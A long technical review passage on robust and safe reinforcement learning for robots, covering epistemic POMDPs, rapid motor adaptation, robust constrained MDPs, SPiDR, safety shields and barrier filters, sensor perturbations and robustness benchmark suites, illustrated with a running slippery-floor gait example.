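Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that a robot trained in only a few worlds needs a belief about which world it is in, even if its sensors are good. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is better.

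The map contains all the information, but the robot has seen too few maps to interpret a new one reliably. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a partially observed MDP (POMDP), in which the policy does not observe the whole state. In their version, called the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins with a random draw from the MDPs consistent with the training data, and the policy does not observe which one was drawn. If the prior over MDPs is right, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

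They demonstrated the problem with a guessing game on pictures of clothes. The policy has to name the item, each wrong guess costs 1, and it can guess up to 20 times. A policy trained with a standard algorithm on 10,000 pictures always gave the same answer to the same picture, so if its first guess was wrong it repeated the mistake until the game ended. Suppose the training data leave two possible labels for a new picture, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The expected numbers of wrong guesses are:

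- Always guess the likelier label: 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Guess at random, without memory, in the best proportions (two thirds to one third): 0.8
- Guess the likelier label, then the other: 0.2

The best policy for an unfamiliar world therefore generally needs memory, or randomness if it has no memory. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that this policy may take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible worlds. The test step is an example, since it wastes 0.1 on either floor if the robot already knows which floor it is on. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere, as maximum-entropy training does, can fail badly because the policy should be random only where it is uncertain.

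LEEP, an algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues, trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. Where the four disagree, the combined policy spreads its probability over several actions. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels, LEEP had higher test returns than PPO in three and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, and LEEP avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate the full set of environments that fit the data.

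### A teacher that sees the context and a student that estimates it

Robot engineers mostly avoid explicit beliefs and train a network to estimate the context from recent movement. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, made this approach popular with a method called rapid motor adaptation. They used a small four-legged robot, the 12 kg Unitree A1, and trained it entirely in simulation:

1. The simulator draws a context of 17 numbers for the payload and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground.
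2. An encoder, which is a small neural network, compresses these into 8 numbers z. The teacher policy receives z with the robot's state and its previous action, and chooses target angles for the 12 joints. PPO trains the encoder and the policy together for 1.2 billion steps, which takes about a day on a desktop computer.
3. A student network, the adaptation module, receives the states and actions of the last half second and outputs an estimate ẑ. Training minimises the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖², since the simulator can compute the true z. During this phase the robot walks using the student's own estimates, so the data include the stumbles that bad estimates cause.
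4. On the real robot, the student updates ẑ 10 times a second and the policy chooses actions 100 times a second. Neither network learns any further.

The student can work because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement depends on the load, the motors and the ground. It does not have to recover all 17 numbers, because the encoding can represent two causes the same way if they have the same effect on the robot and need the same response.

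In simulation, Kumar and colleagues tested slightly wider ranges than in training and redrew the context about once a second.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Teacher, with the true context | 76.2% |
| Student's estimate of the encoding | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation, no context | 62.4% |
| Student's estimate of the 17 physical values | 56.5% |
| Teacher's policy with the adaptation module off | 52.1% |

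On the real robot, the method succeeded in 90% of runs over an oily plastic sheet and 70% of runs on steps along a hiking trail. The robot could carry up to 12 kg, twice the training maximum, with a high success rate. With the adaptation module off, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it stopped moving forward.

Unlike the Bayes-adaptive equation, this training gives the teacher no reason to test the floor, because it already sees the context. In the running example, the teacher would choose the right gait without taking the test step, so the student would have to identify the floor from ordinary walking.

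### Newer adapters on legged and humanoid robots

Later papers differ on what the student should estimate. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, returned to estimating physical quantities, which engineers can inspect during a trial. Their estimator infers the range of each joint and the mass of the trunk from the last 0.4 seconds of movement. In simulation, policies using physical estimates and policies using encodings both performed nearly as well as one that received the true values. This is consistent with the 56.5% in the table above, because the estimator only had to recognise changes in joint range and mass, which is much easier than separating 17 causes.

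*SplitAdapter* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used two encodings for a Unitree G1 humanoid that carries boxes. One describes the load and the other describes differences in the robot's own dynamics, so that a heavy box is less likely to be confused with weak motors. In simulation, the robot completed 86 of 90 tasks with two encodings and 81 with one. On the real robot, it completed 26 of 27, against 16 for the same base policy without adaptation. These trials used a single box shape and an external motion-capture system to locate the robot and the box.

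Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) argue in *LocoFormer* that half a second of memory is too little for larger changes. They trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots, with up to 18 seconds of memory and no teacher. The memory carries over between attempts, and training maximises the total reward across them, so an early fall can be worthwhile if the policy walks better afterwards. This is close to the Bayes-adaptive objective, with memory in place of an explicit belief. On ten unseen simulated robots, the policy scored an average of 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot scored 0.99. The general policy required about 500 times as much computation as a policy for one robot.

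A slower alternative is to record data from the changed robot and retrain. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for a 19 kg two-legged robot with a 15 kg pack, and again on an oily floor. For each condition they recorded about 30 minutes of movement under 20 different policies, used the data to adjust a neural network that predicts the robot's motion, and retrained the policy inside that network. In simulation, the retrained policy succeeded 97% of the time with the pack and 99% on the slippery floor, compared with 70% and 95% for rapid motor adaptation. Plain domain randomisation over the same wide range scored zero because the robot learned to walk on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure.

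The next table gives results on real robots. Li and colleagues published scaled scores, from which the percentages follow.

| Study and condition | Trials per policy | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one leg limited to 30% of its range | 10 | 20% | 80% |
| Li and colleagues, one leg limited to 10% | 10 | 0% | 30% |
| Li and colleagues, 5 kg pack | 10 | 0% | 50% |
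| Kang and colleagues, 6 kg box | 9 | 22% | 89% |
| Dai and colleagues, 15 kg pack | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| Dai and colleagues, oily floor | 5 | 0% | 100% |

Adaptation helped in every condition, although the exact rates are uncertain because they come from five or ten trials. The most severe conditions remain hard. Li and colleagues describe walking as stable with a fully locked leg and with a 5 kg pack, but their robot failed in most trials with the leg limited to 10% and in half of the trials with the pack.

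### Learning without a single prior

All these methods depend on a prior, either an explicit belief or the mix of training worlds. A worst-case planner needs no prior, but it does not learn which part of its uncertainty set contains the real system. Some theorists combine the two approaches by giving the learner several imprecise hypotheses, each a credal set (a closed, convex set of probability distributions). One hypothesis might be that the fast gait leads to a fall in 5% to 15% of crossings, and another that the figure is 40% to 60%. The learner uses data to learn which range is right, but always assumes the worst case within that range because the true probability may change from one crossing to the next.

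*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves limits on the regret of such learners in bandit problems, where the learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions ("arms") and there is no changing state. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains that this kind of regret is measured against a learner that knows the right hypothesis from the start, but not which distribution within it will come next. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory to robust MDPs, including hypotheses that predict the result of only one action in each state.

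Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working agent of this kind. It follows infra-Bayesianism, a theory for cases where the true environment may match none of the learner's precise models. The agent stores each model with a weight λ and an offset k, and values a plan by its worst score over the models, where

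score = λ × (expected reward under the model) + k

After an observation, the agent multiplies each model's weight by that model's probability for the observation. It adds to the model's offset the expected reward from the outcomes that did not happen, and then rescales all the scores. If a model's probability for the observation was only 0.01, its weight becomes so small that later choices barely affect its score. The offset keeps later choices consistent with the original plan, which ordinary updating of each model in a set does not guarantee.

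In the main experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the higher chance of reward also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets correspond to a 1% chance per pull over 100 rounds. The agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is more likely to give a reward, but assigns no probability to the world being risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that do.

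| Agent | Risky worlds | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 99% | 65% | 609.6 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% | 0% | 39.6 |
| Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior, but far better than one whose prior is badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to high regret. Its median regret of 39.6 means that it chose the arm with the lower reward in 99 rounds out of 100.

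Planning for the worst case can also discourage learning. In the floor example, a worst-case planner rejects the test step because, on a wet floor, the test loses 0.1 and does not change the gait. It would reject the test even if the robot had to cross the same floor a thousand times. A planner that minimises the largest regret would take the test. The experiment provides little evidence about robots so far, since the agent handles only small problems in which the state does not change.

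### When the estimate is wrong, dangerous to obtain or late

Critics of adaptation point out that an estimator always produces an answer, even for conditions that were absent from its training. If the robot has trained on dry and wet floors, its student network has to place foam somewhere between the two. If it classifies foam as wet, the robot uses the careful gait and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, whereas the fast gait without a test would have earned 4. Real robots have sometimes done better. Kumar and colleagues' A1 robot crossed a foam mattress in every trial, although it had trained only on hard ground.

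An estimate can also be wrong even when the simulator can represent the true value. Dai and colleagues tried classical system identification, which adjusts the simulator's mass and friction until it reproduces the recorded movements. On the slippery floor, this method estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the policy trained for 0.89 failed every test. Their own method succeeded with the same recordings. It makes several predictions of each movement and penalises the policy for entering states where those predictions differ. Without this penalty, the success rate on the slippery floor fell from 94% to 78%.

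Collecting the data can itself damage the robot. Kumar and colleagues thought even three to five minutes of trial walking might be impractical on rocky ground, because an untrained robot would fall too often. Dai and colleagues needed 30 minutes, and the data had to be varied, because a network trained on recordings of a single policy predicted steady walking for another policy that immediately collapsed in the simulator. They reduced the risk by using only policies that could still control the robot, and left safer data collection to future work. The robots of Liu and colleagues also learned from falls, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not on a staircase. One robot, which balanced on two legs without ankle motors, fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

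Sudden changes cause trouble even for an accurate estimator, because the policy acts on the old estimate until enough new data arrive. Li and colleagues' estimates took about 0.4 seconds to catch up. Liu and colleagues' policy took two to three seconds to adapt after a knee locked, and seven to eight after the engineers cut off the robot's lower legs. A robot whose mass sits one metre above a single foot nearly doubles its lean in 0.4 seconds if nothing corrects it, and from a lean of one degree it hits the ground within two seconds. Four-legged robots have more time because they can rest on their other legs. Li and colleagues show successful recoveries from sudden changes, but they measured success rates only in trials where the leg was limited or the pack was in place from the start.

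## Keeping safety limits when the model is wrong

A robot can have a high worst-case return and still fall often. Suppose an upright crossing with the fast gait scored 30 points instead of 10. The fast gait would then score 27 on dry floors and 15 on wet ones, compared with 6 for the careful gait. Even a worst-case planner would pick the fast gait, although the robot would fall in half of its wet crossings. Supporters of explicit safety limits therefore want a constrained MDP, which has a separate cost signal and a budget for that cost. The drawer-opening arm that broke its limits in every episode had no cost signal to learn from.

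### Turning a budget into a price

Training in a constrained MDP looks for

max over π of J(π, P), subject to C(π, P) ≤ d

where C is the expected total cost and d is the budget. With a cost of 1 per fall, C for a single crossing is the chance of a fall.

The usual solution method, called primal-dual, uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, as Andam and colleagues did for their limit on lost return. Here λ acts as a price on cost, and the algorithm trains the policy to maximise

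J(π, P) − λ [ C(π, P) − d ]

while it adjusts λ to bring the cost to the budget. Suppose the robot walks only on dry floors and may fall in at most 5% of crossings. The fast gait earns 9 with 0.1 falls, and the careful gait earns 6 with none. At λ = 30 the two are equally good, since 9 − 30 × 0.1 = 6. The best policy tosses a fair coin between them, earns 7.5 and falls in exactly 5% of crossings. The priced problem has the same best value, 6 + 30 × 0.05 = 7.5.

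This agreement, called strong duality, holds for constrained MDPs if some policy stays strictly below the limit, as *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) explains. With a single model, the reward minus λ times the cost is another reward, so the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP. CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation), another common method, does not use the multiplier λ. It updates the policy to lower the cost when the estimated cost is above the limit, and to raise the reward otherwise.

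Both methods enforce the limit only in the models they train on. An engineer who uses domain randomisation would naturally limit the average cost over the simulated worlds, but this average can hide a dangerous world, just as an average return can. Suppose the limit on the probability of a fall is 0.2, and 80% of the floors are dry. With the fast gait, the robot falls with probability 0.1 on a dry floor and 0.5 on a wet one. The average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, so the gait passes. For a customer whose floor is always wet, however, the probability of a fall is two and a half times the limit.

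### A limit that holds in every model

A robust constrained MDP requires the policy to meet the limit in every model in the uncertainty set:

max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ], subject to [ max over P in U of C(π, P) ] ≤ d

If U contains dry and wet floors, the robot may use the fast gait in at most 40% of crossings, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The two inner searches may find different models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-state example to prove that strong duality can then fail. We can think of the states as a robot's workstation and an inspection point. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step at the workstation, but it has to visit the inspection point often enough. Each attempt to go there succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and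 after a success the robot returns to the workstation one step later. The worst model for the reward has a success probability of 0.75, because successful trips take the robot away from work, whereas the worst model for the inspections has a probability of 0.25.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and the required discounted total of inspections is 0.1. The best policy without memory attempts the trip 42% of the time and earns at least 1.727, while the Lagrangian dual has a value of 1.755. For any multiplier, the optimal policy in the Lagrangian problem is either never to leave, which breaks the limit, or to try at every step, which earns only 1.455 in the worst case. A robot could reach 1.755 by choosing between these two plans with a weighted coin toss at the start of the episode, but it would have to remember the result. The gap is under 2% here, and Ma and colleagues point out that a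 primal-dual algorithm can still find a good policy when there is a gap. However, the standard proof that it will find one no longer applies.

Finding the right penalty weight would not be enough either. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a change of action improves the objective in its worst model but raises the constraint cost in another. The two gradients cancel, and training stops at a poor policy. They proposed following only the gradient with the larger shortfall at each step, and claimed that this finds a near-optimal policy, but an erratum now withdraws that claim. When there are several limits, even deciding whether any memoryless policy meets all of them is NP-hard. This follows from the hardness result for linked costs in *Revisiting Subgradient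 Dominance in Robust MDPs*, on which Kitamura also worked.

### What the 2025 algorithms guarantee

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, extends CRPO to worst-case values. It records the best return so far among policies that met the limits, and treats this return as another limit. In a small grid world, RRPO learned a long path that stayed safe when the ground became slippery, while CRPO learned the shortest path, which became unsafe.

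RRPO's error shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, but only down to a remainder proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the largest total-variation distance between any two of its models. For the fast gait on dry and wet floors, this distance is 0.4. The remainder applies to the safety limits as well as the return, so the finished policy may exceed its limits by an amount that more training does not remove. Ma and colleagues left this term out of their first version, and the mistake emerged in a public review discussion. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) also avoids Lagrange multipliers, for limits on the average cost per step.

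Memory helps in robust MDPs with safety constraints, although an ordinary robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set doesn't need it. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, show this with a robot that must complete at least one safety check per episode on average. On its way the robot gets either a reward of 1 or a check, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. At the end it chooses between the same two options. A robot that remembers what it got chooses the other, so it always finishes with one check and a reward of 1. A robot without memory has to choose the check 60% of the time to meet the limit in the worst model, and its worst-case reward is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

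Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining budget to the state. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, their algorithm needs about

S × A × H⁵ / ε²

samples to bring both the loss of reward and the breach of the limit below ε. With 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, this is 1.6 billion, apart from constants and logarithms. The ordinary problem of similar size needed about four million, though part of the difference arises because the model here may change at every step. Halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 4, compared with 16 for RRPO.

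The algorithm is also stricter than a limit on the average, because the remaining budget must suffice from every state it reaches. An average limit of 0.2 falls per crossing permits a fall in one crossing out of five, but after a fall the remaining budget is −0.8, which no policy can meet.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

These algorithms need a finite table of states. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) introduces RAMU, a method for neural networks that needs only one training environment and no adversary.

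After each step from s to s′, RAMU generates five alternative next states by scaling the movement in every coordinate by a random percentage, up to 20% either way. It estimates the return and future cost from each, then sorts the returns and the costs separately from worst to best, so the worst return and the worst cost can come from different imagined models. It then takes a weighted average of each list, using weights set by a formula called the Wang transform. At the setting Queeney and Benosman used, the worst of the five gets a weight of 0.46 and the best 0.06, whereas a plain average would give each 0.2.

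Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution over models within a certain set, so the method doesn't have to search for that distribution. They tested it on five simulated tasks, where a policy could violate its safety condition in at most 100 of 1,000 steps on average. The table gives reward and cost relative to ordinary constrained training across many test environments with altered physics.

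| Training method | Policies within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, parameter varied in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that takes over 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

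Most of RAMU's improvement comes from using imagined models, since weighting them equally already raises the share of policies that keep within the limit from 51% to 74%. Domain randomisation was nearly as safe as RAMU when the engineers varied the right parameter, but hardly safer than ordinary training when they varied the wrong one. However, a fifth of the RAMU policies still broke the limit. RAMU's imagined models also stay within 20% of the training environment, whereas a robot stuck in foam moves 100% less than its model predicts.

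### SPiDR and the cost of simulator error

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, keep domain randomisation and change only the cost signal. Their starting point is a bound on the real cost of a policy:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL / (1 − γ) × D

D is the average Wasserstein distance between the next states the simulators predict and the real machine's next states, measured along the policy's simulated path. L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. An error of size D in one step can therefore raise the expected future cost by as much as L × D, and multiplying by γ / (1 − γ) sums these increases over the discounted episode.

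Suppose the simulated cost is 4.7 and the budget is 5, so the policy passes in simulation. With γ = 0.9, L = 0.5 and D = 0.1, the extra term is 9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The real cost could therefore be as high as 5.15, which is over budget. The policy can bring this bound back within budget by lowering its simulated cost to 4.55 or by avoiding the states where the simulators are least accurate. Halving D would lower the bound from 5.15 to 4.925.

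Nobody can measure D before the robot runs. SPiDR instead measures how far the simulators disagree, and trains as follows:

1. As in ordinary domain randomisation, many simulators with randomly drawn physics run the current policy.
2. At every step, n further simulators with other parameters start from the same state and action, and each produces a next state.
3. The algorithm computes the variance of every coordinate across these n next states and adds the variances up. The sum is the disagreement v(s, a).
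4. It replaces the cost c with c + λv, where the weight λ stays fixed during training.
5. Any method for constrained MDPs then trains the policy on the new cost.

A careful step on flat ground leads to nearly the same posture in every simulator, so its penalty is small. A fast step may slide in some simulators and grip in others, so it gets a larger penalty, which discourages it. In the three simulated tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of extra simulators, eight were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

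As and colleagues tested the policies on two real machines. A remote-controlled car had to reach a goal among three obstacles, with a cost that rose with its speed at impact. A four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to follow speed commands, with a cost of 1 for each step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. Each policy had 5 trials on the car or 10 on the robot. SPiDR's policies stayed within the cost limits on both machines. Policies trained with domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but clearly exceeded them on both real machines.

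The caution reduced performance only slightly. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the policies from plain domain randomisation drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulator to robot. RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of them. That comparison is uneven, because RAMU was trained in a single simulator without randomised physics. As and colleagues suggest that combining the two might transfer better.

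Simpler remedies did not work. When As and colleagues set the simulated budget to zero, the solver could not find a policy that met it, and the real car still exceeded its actual budget. In a simulated version of the task, widening the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomisation safe either. A tighter budget requires the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty requires it mainly where the predictions differ.

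### When the simulators agree and are wrong

As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the penalised limit also meets the real one if the penalty is at least as large as the true error. Their per-step formula gives a penalty that is larger than necessary, which is safe, because it includes a factor of 1 / (1 − γ) already accounted for by the sum over the episode. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is ten times larger than the bound requires. However, their experiments use λv as the penalty, and they give no formula for λ.

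The engineers chose λ partly on the real machines. They started with a high value and lowered it until the real cost came close to the budget. This can keep every trial safe if the first value is high enough, but choosing that value requires prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy. The later, better-performing policies also depend on real data, although the robot learned only in simulation.

A second theorem bounds the true error by a multiple of the disagreement, plus terms that shrink as n grows and a term proportional to ε, the KL divergence between the real system and the average simulator. Adding simulators doesn't shrink ε, and ε is infinite if the real robot can do something that no simulator allows. If all the simulators have hard floors, they all predict that the careful gait will not get stuck, so v stays small no matter how many simulators there are.

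An example of unsafe domain randomisation from As and colleagues' own work shows how little disagreement between simulators can reveal about an error they share. The agent chooses once between two actions, each of which can lead to a state that costs 1 at every later step or to one that costs nothing. In every simulator, the riskier action reaches the costly state with probability 0.6 and the safer one with probability 0.5. The real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 5.4, the riskier action just meets the budget in simulation but costs 6.3 in reality. Because the simulators are identical, v measures only the ordinary randomness of the outcome. It is 0.24 for the riskier action and 0.25 for the safer one, so the safer action receives a slightly larger penalty.

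The penalty has worked better in experiments than this example suggests. In six simulated tasks, the test physics differed from the training physics in ways the simulators did not cover, such as tyre forces that the car's training model left out. SPiDR met the limit in all six, and λv exceeded the actual gap in cost every time, though only barely on a humanoid.

### Filters that override the policy

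Control engineers often leave the policy unchanged and check its actions before the machine carries them out. Many of these safety filters use a control barrier function h(s), which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe region. The filter lets h shrink by only a limited fraction per step and replaces any action that would break this rule with the nearest one that satisfies it.

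Suppose a safety filter allows a robot's distance from the top of a staircase to shrink by at most 20% per step. At one metre the robot may advance 20 cm, and at 10 cm only 2 cm. With a correct model it never reaches the edge. Now suppose each step can slide 5 cm further than the model predicts. At 6 cm from the edge the filter permits a step of 1.2 cm, the robot moves 6.2 cm, and it falls. The engineer can subtract a margin of 5 cm from every predicted distance, but the permitted step then reaches zero at 25 cm, and the robot can't go any closer. The margin also fails if the floor is more slippery than the engineer assumed.

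A shield is a similar filter for systems with random outcomes. Standard shields assume that the relevant transition probabilities are exact. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows that using estimates instead can be unsafe. Suppose the robot fell in 2 of 20 recorded crossings. The estimated fall rate is 0.1, so a shield with a limit of 0.2 would always permit the fast gait. But with so few crossings, a 95% interval extends slightly above 0.3, and at a true rate of 0.3 the robot would fall 1.5 times as often as the limit allows.

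Their shield uses an uncertainty set that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. For every state it computes an upper limit β(s) on the chance of an accident under the safest policy and the worst model:

β(s) = minₐ [ max Σ p(s′) β(s′) ], with β = 1 after an accident

The maximum is over the distributions p in U(s, a). During use, the shield tracks the remaining budget of accident probability. It permits a choice of actions only if the policy can divide that budget among the possible next states, give each at least β(s′), and stay within the total in the worst model. With a worst-case fall rate of 0.3, the robot may use the fast gait two thirds of the time, since 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2. As data accumulate and the interval narrows around 0.1, the shield comes to permit the fast gait every time.

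Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe in every model of the set. The protection applies during and after learning, which a primal-dual method cannot guarantee. In their experiments, shields built on point estimates sometimes let the agent violate the safety limit, and returns under the robust shield rose with the number of samples.

The shield needs a finite description of the states that matter for safety, which is hard to produce for a walking robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds. As with any uncertainty set built from data, the guarantee also covers only the system the samples came from, which may be a simulator.

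### Safe policies with faulty sensors

All these methods assume the policy and any filter receive the true state. Zuxin Liu and colleagues dropped that assumption in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022). They found that policies that stay within their safety limits when readings are correct can violate those limits when an adversary alters the readings slightly. An adversary that tried to raise the policy's reward was among the most harmful.

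That result makes sense if the safety limit is what keeps the reward from rising. Suppose a delivery robot gets more reward the faster it drives and has a speed limit of 2 metres per second. The best safe policy is to drive at exactly that speed. If the speed sensor reads 10% low, the robot drives at about 2.2 metres per second, which breaks the limit but increases the reward, so an engineer who watches only the reward would see an improvement.

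Adversarial training and sensitivity penalties developed for ordinary policies protect the return, so they do not necessarily keep a policy within its safety limits. Later work trains policies against the worst-case cost instead. *TCRL* (2026) considers errors that are linked over time, such as those from a drifting sensor. It estimates the worst-case cost at each state during training, and the resulting policies stayed safe under both linked and independent errors.

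A safety filter offers little extra protection if it uses the same faulty sensor as the controller. If the robot's estimated distance from the edge of the staircase is 5 cm too large, the barrier function allows steps that are too long, as it did when the floor was more slippery than modelled.

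## Test suites for robustness and what they have found

Researchers who introduce a robust method usually choose their own tasks, disturbances and scoring to test it, which makes results hard to compare. For example, published worst-case returns for the sensitivity penalty on the same simulated walker differ by a factor of about seven. A test suite is shared software that sets the same tasks, disturbances and scoring for every method. Researchers have published at least eight suites for robustness since 2020. RobustRLlib, released in October 2026, compares the largest number of robust methods.

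### What a test has to specify

A test on a slippery floor needs to specify how slippery the floor is and whether that changes, because both affect the result. Chen and colleagues, who built RobustRLlib, define each test by the source of the shift, the quantity it changes, the mode (how the software picks the change), the size of the change, how often the software picks a new one, and a random seed that lets others repeat the test. Some tests also have a schedule, such as a slow loss of motor strength. The table shows three of their tests for the one-legged hopper.

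| | Weak motors | Noisy sensors | Shoves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Dynamics | Observation | Dynamics |
| Quantity changed | Motor strength | Every sensor reading | Force on the torso |
| Mode | Fixed value | Random | Intermittent |
| Size | 80% of normal | Standard deviation of 0.10 | 60 newtons |
| Timing | Constant for the episode | New noise at every step | 12 steps out of every 250 |

In the adversarial version of the sensor test, an algorithm searches at every step for false readings, within 0.02 or 0.05 of the true ones, that change the policy's action. This attack is weaker than one trained to lower the return over a whole episode, as in ATLA, so a policy can pass one "adversarial" test and fail another that allows errors of the same size in the readings.

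The timing of a disturbance can matter as much as its size. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) tested controllers that balance a pole on a moving cart. Even a very large jump in the sensor readings barely affected any of the controllers when it lasted only two steps, but a sawtooth wave, which repeatedly builds up and drops back, soon brought all their returns close to zero.

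A test also has to specify whether the shift acts during training. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cases. In "in-training" tests, the disturbance is present during both training and testing, which shows whether an algorithm can learn despite it. In "post-training" tests, the disturbance appears only after training, which shows whether a finished policy can cope with something new. When Gu and colleagues added noise to the readings or commands of a simulated running robot, PPO's return fell faster in the post-training tests. Faulty rewards do harm only during learning, so Chen and colleagues corrupt rewards in training and test the policy under normal conditions.

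### How the choice of score changes the ranking

Suppose a suite tests the fast and careful gaits on ten floors, eight dry and two wet, with many crossings of each. The two gaits then get these scores:

| Score | Fast gait | Careful gait |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 8.2 | 6 |
| Return on the worst floor | 5 | 6 |
| CVaR, worst half of crossings | 6.4 | 6 |
| CVaR, worst fifth of crossings | 1 | 6 |
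| Crossings without a fall | 82% | 100% |

Either gait can have the better CVaR, depending on how many of the worst crossings the measure includes. The last row gives the share of episodes that stay within a cost budget, here zero falls, and is informative only alongside the return.

Returns from different tasks have different scales, and a suite has to convert them before it can average them. Chen and colleagues use

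score = 100 × (return − low) / (high − low)

where "low" and "high" are fixed reference returns for each task, often those of a random policy and an expert. A return of 5,000 is worth 43 points on the HalfCheetah robot, whose expert earns 12,135, but 109 points on the Walker2d robot, whose expert earns 4,592. The references therefore determine how much each task contributes to the overall average.

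*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) divides a policy's result under attack by its result without an attack, so 1 means no loss. This ratio can make a poor policy look robust. On a spacecraft-landing task, PPO scored between 1.28 and 1.47 because the small disturbances sometimes happened to improve its weak policy. PPO's best average reward in training was only 122.5, compared with 273.4 and 286 for the other two algorithms, and Mohan and colleagues warn that its scores do not show genuine robustness.

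Dividing total reward by the length of the episode can also hide early failures. Glossop and colleagues score a run by its average reward per step until it ends, so a controller that earns 0.9 per step and drops the pole after 50 steps gets the same score as one that earns 0.9 per step for all 250.

Even the ordinary return can fail to reflect what the user cares about. In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano, then added noise to the readings of the hands and keys. The return stayed within the normal variation between training runs, but the F1 score for note accuracy, which penalises both wrong and missed keys, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. The return also rewards moving the fingertips towards the right keys and saving energy, so a policy can keep much of it while playing the wrong notes.

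### From the Real-World RL Suite to safe-control-gym

The Real-World RL Suite (2020) modified standard control tasks to include practical problems such as delays, alone or in combination. According to Chen and colleagues, its experiments covered shifts in three of the four parts of the decision process (observations, actions, transitions and rewards) but did not include any robust algorithms.

In 2022, safe-control-gym provided simulations of a cart-pole and a small drone in which readings, commands and dynamics could be disturbed. Glossop and colleagues used it to compare two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, with two that train against adversaries, RARL and RAP. RAP draws its adversary from a group. All four controllers coped better with disturbed commands than with disturbed dynamics or readings, and the robust methods had no consistent advantage. When the cart received a sudden, lasting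 push, PPO kept almost its full return at forces up to 5 newtons. RAP did best of the four when random noise disturbed the commands, but worst when the disturbance was a short impulse.

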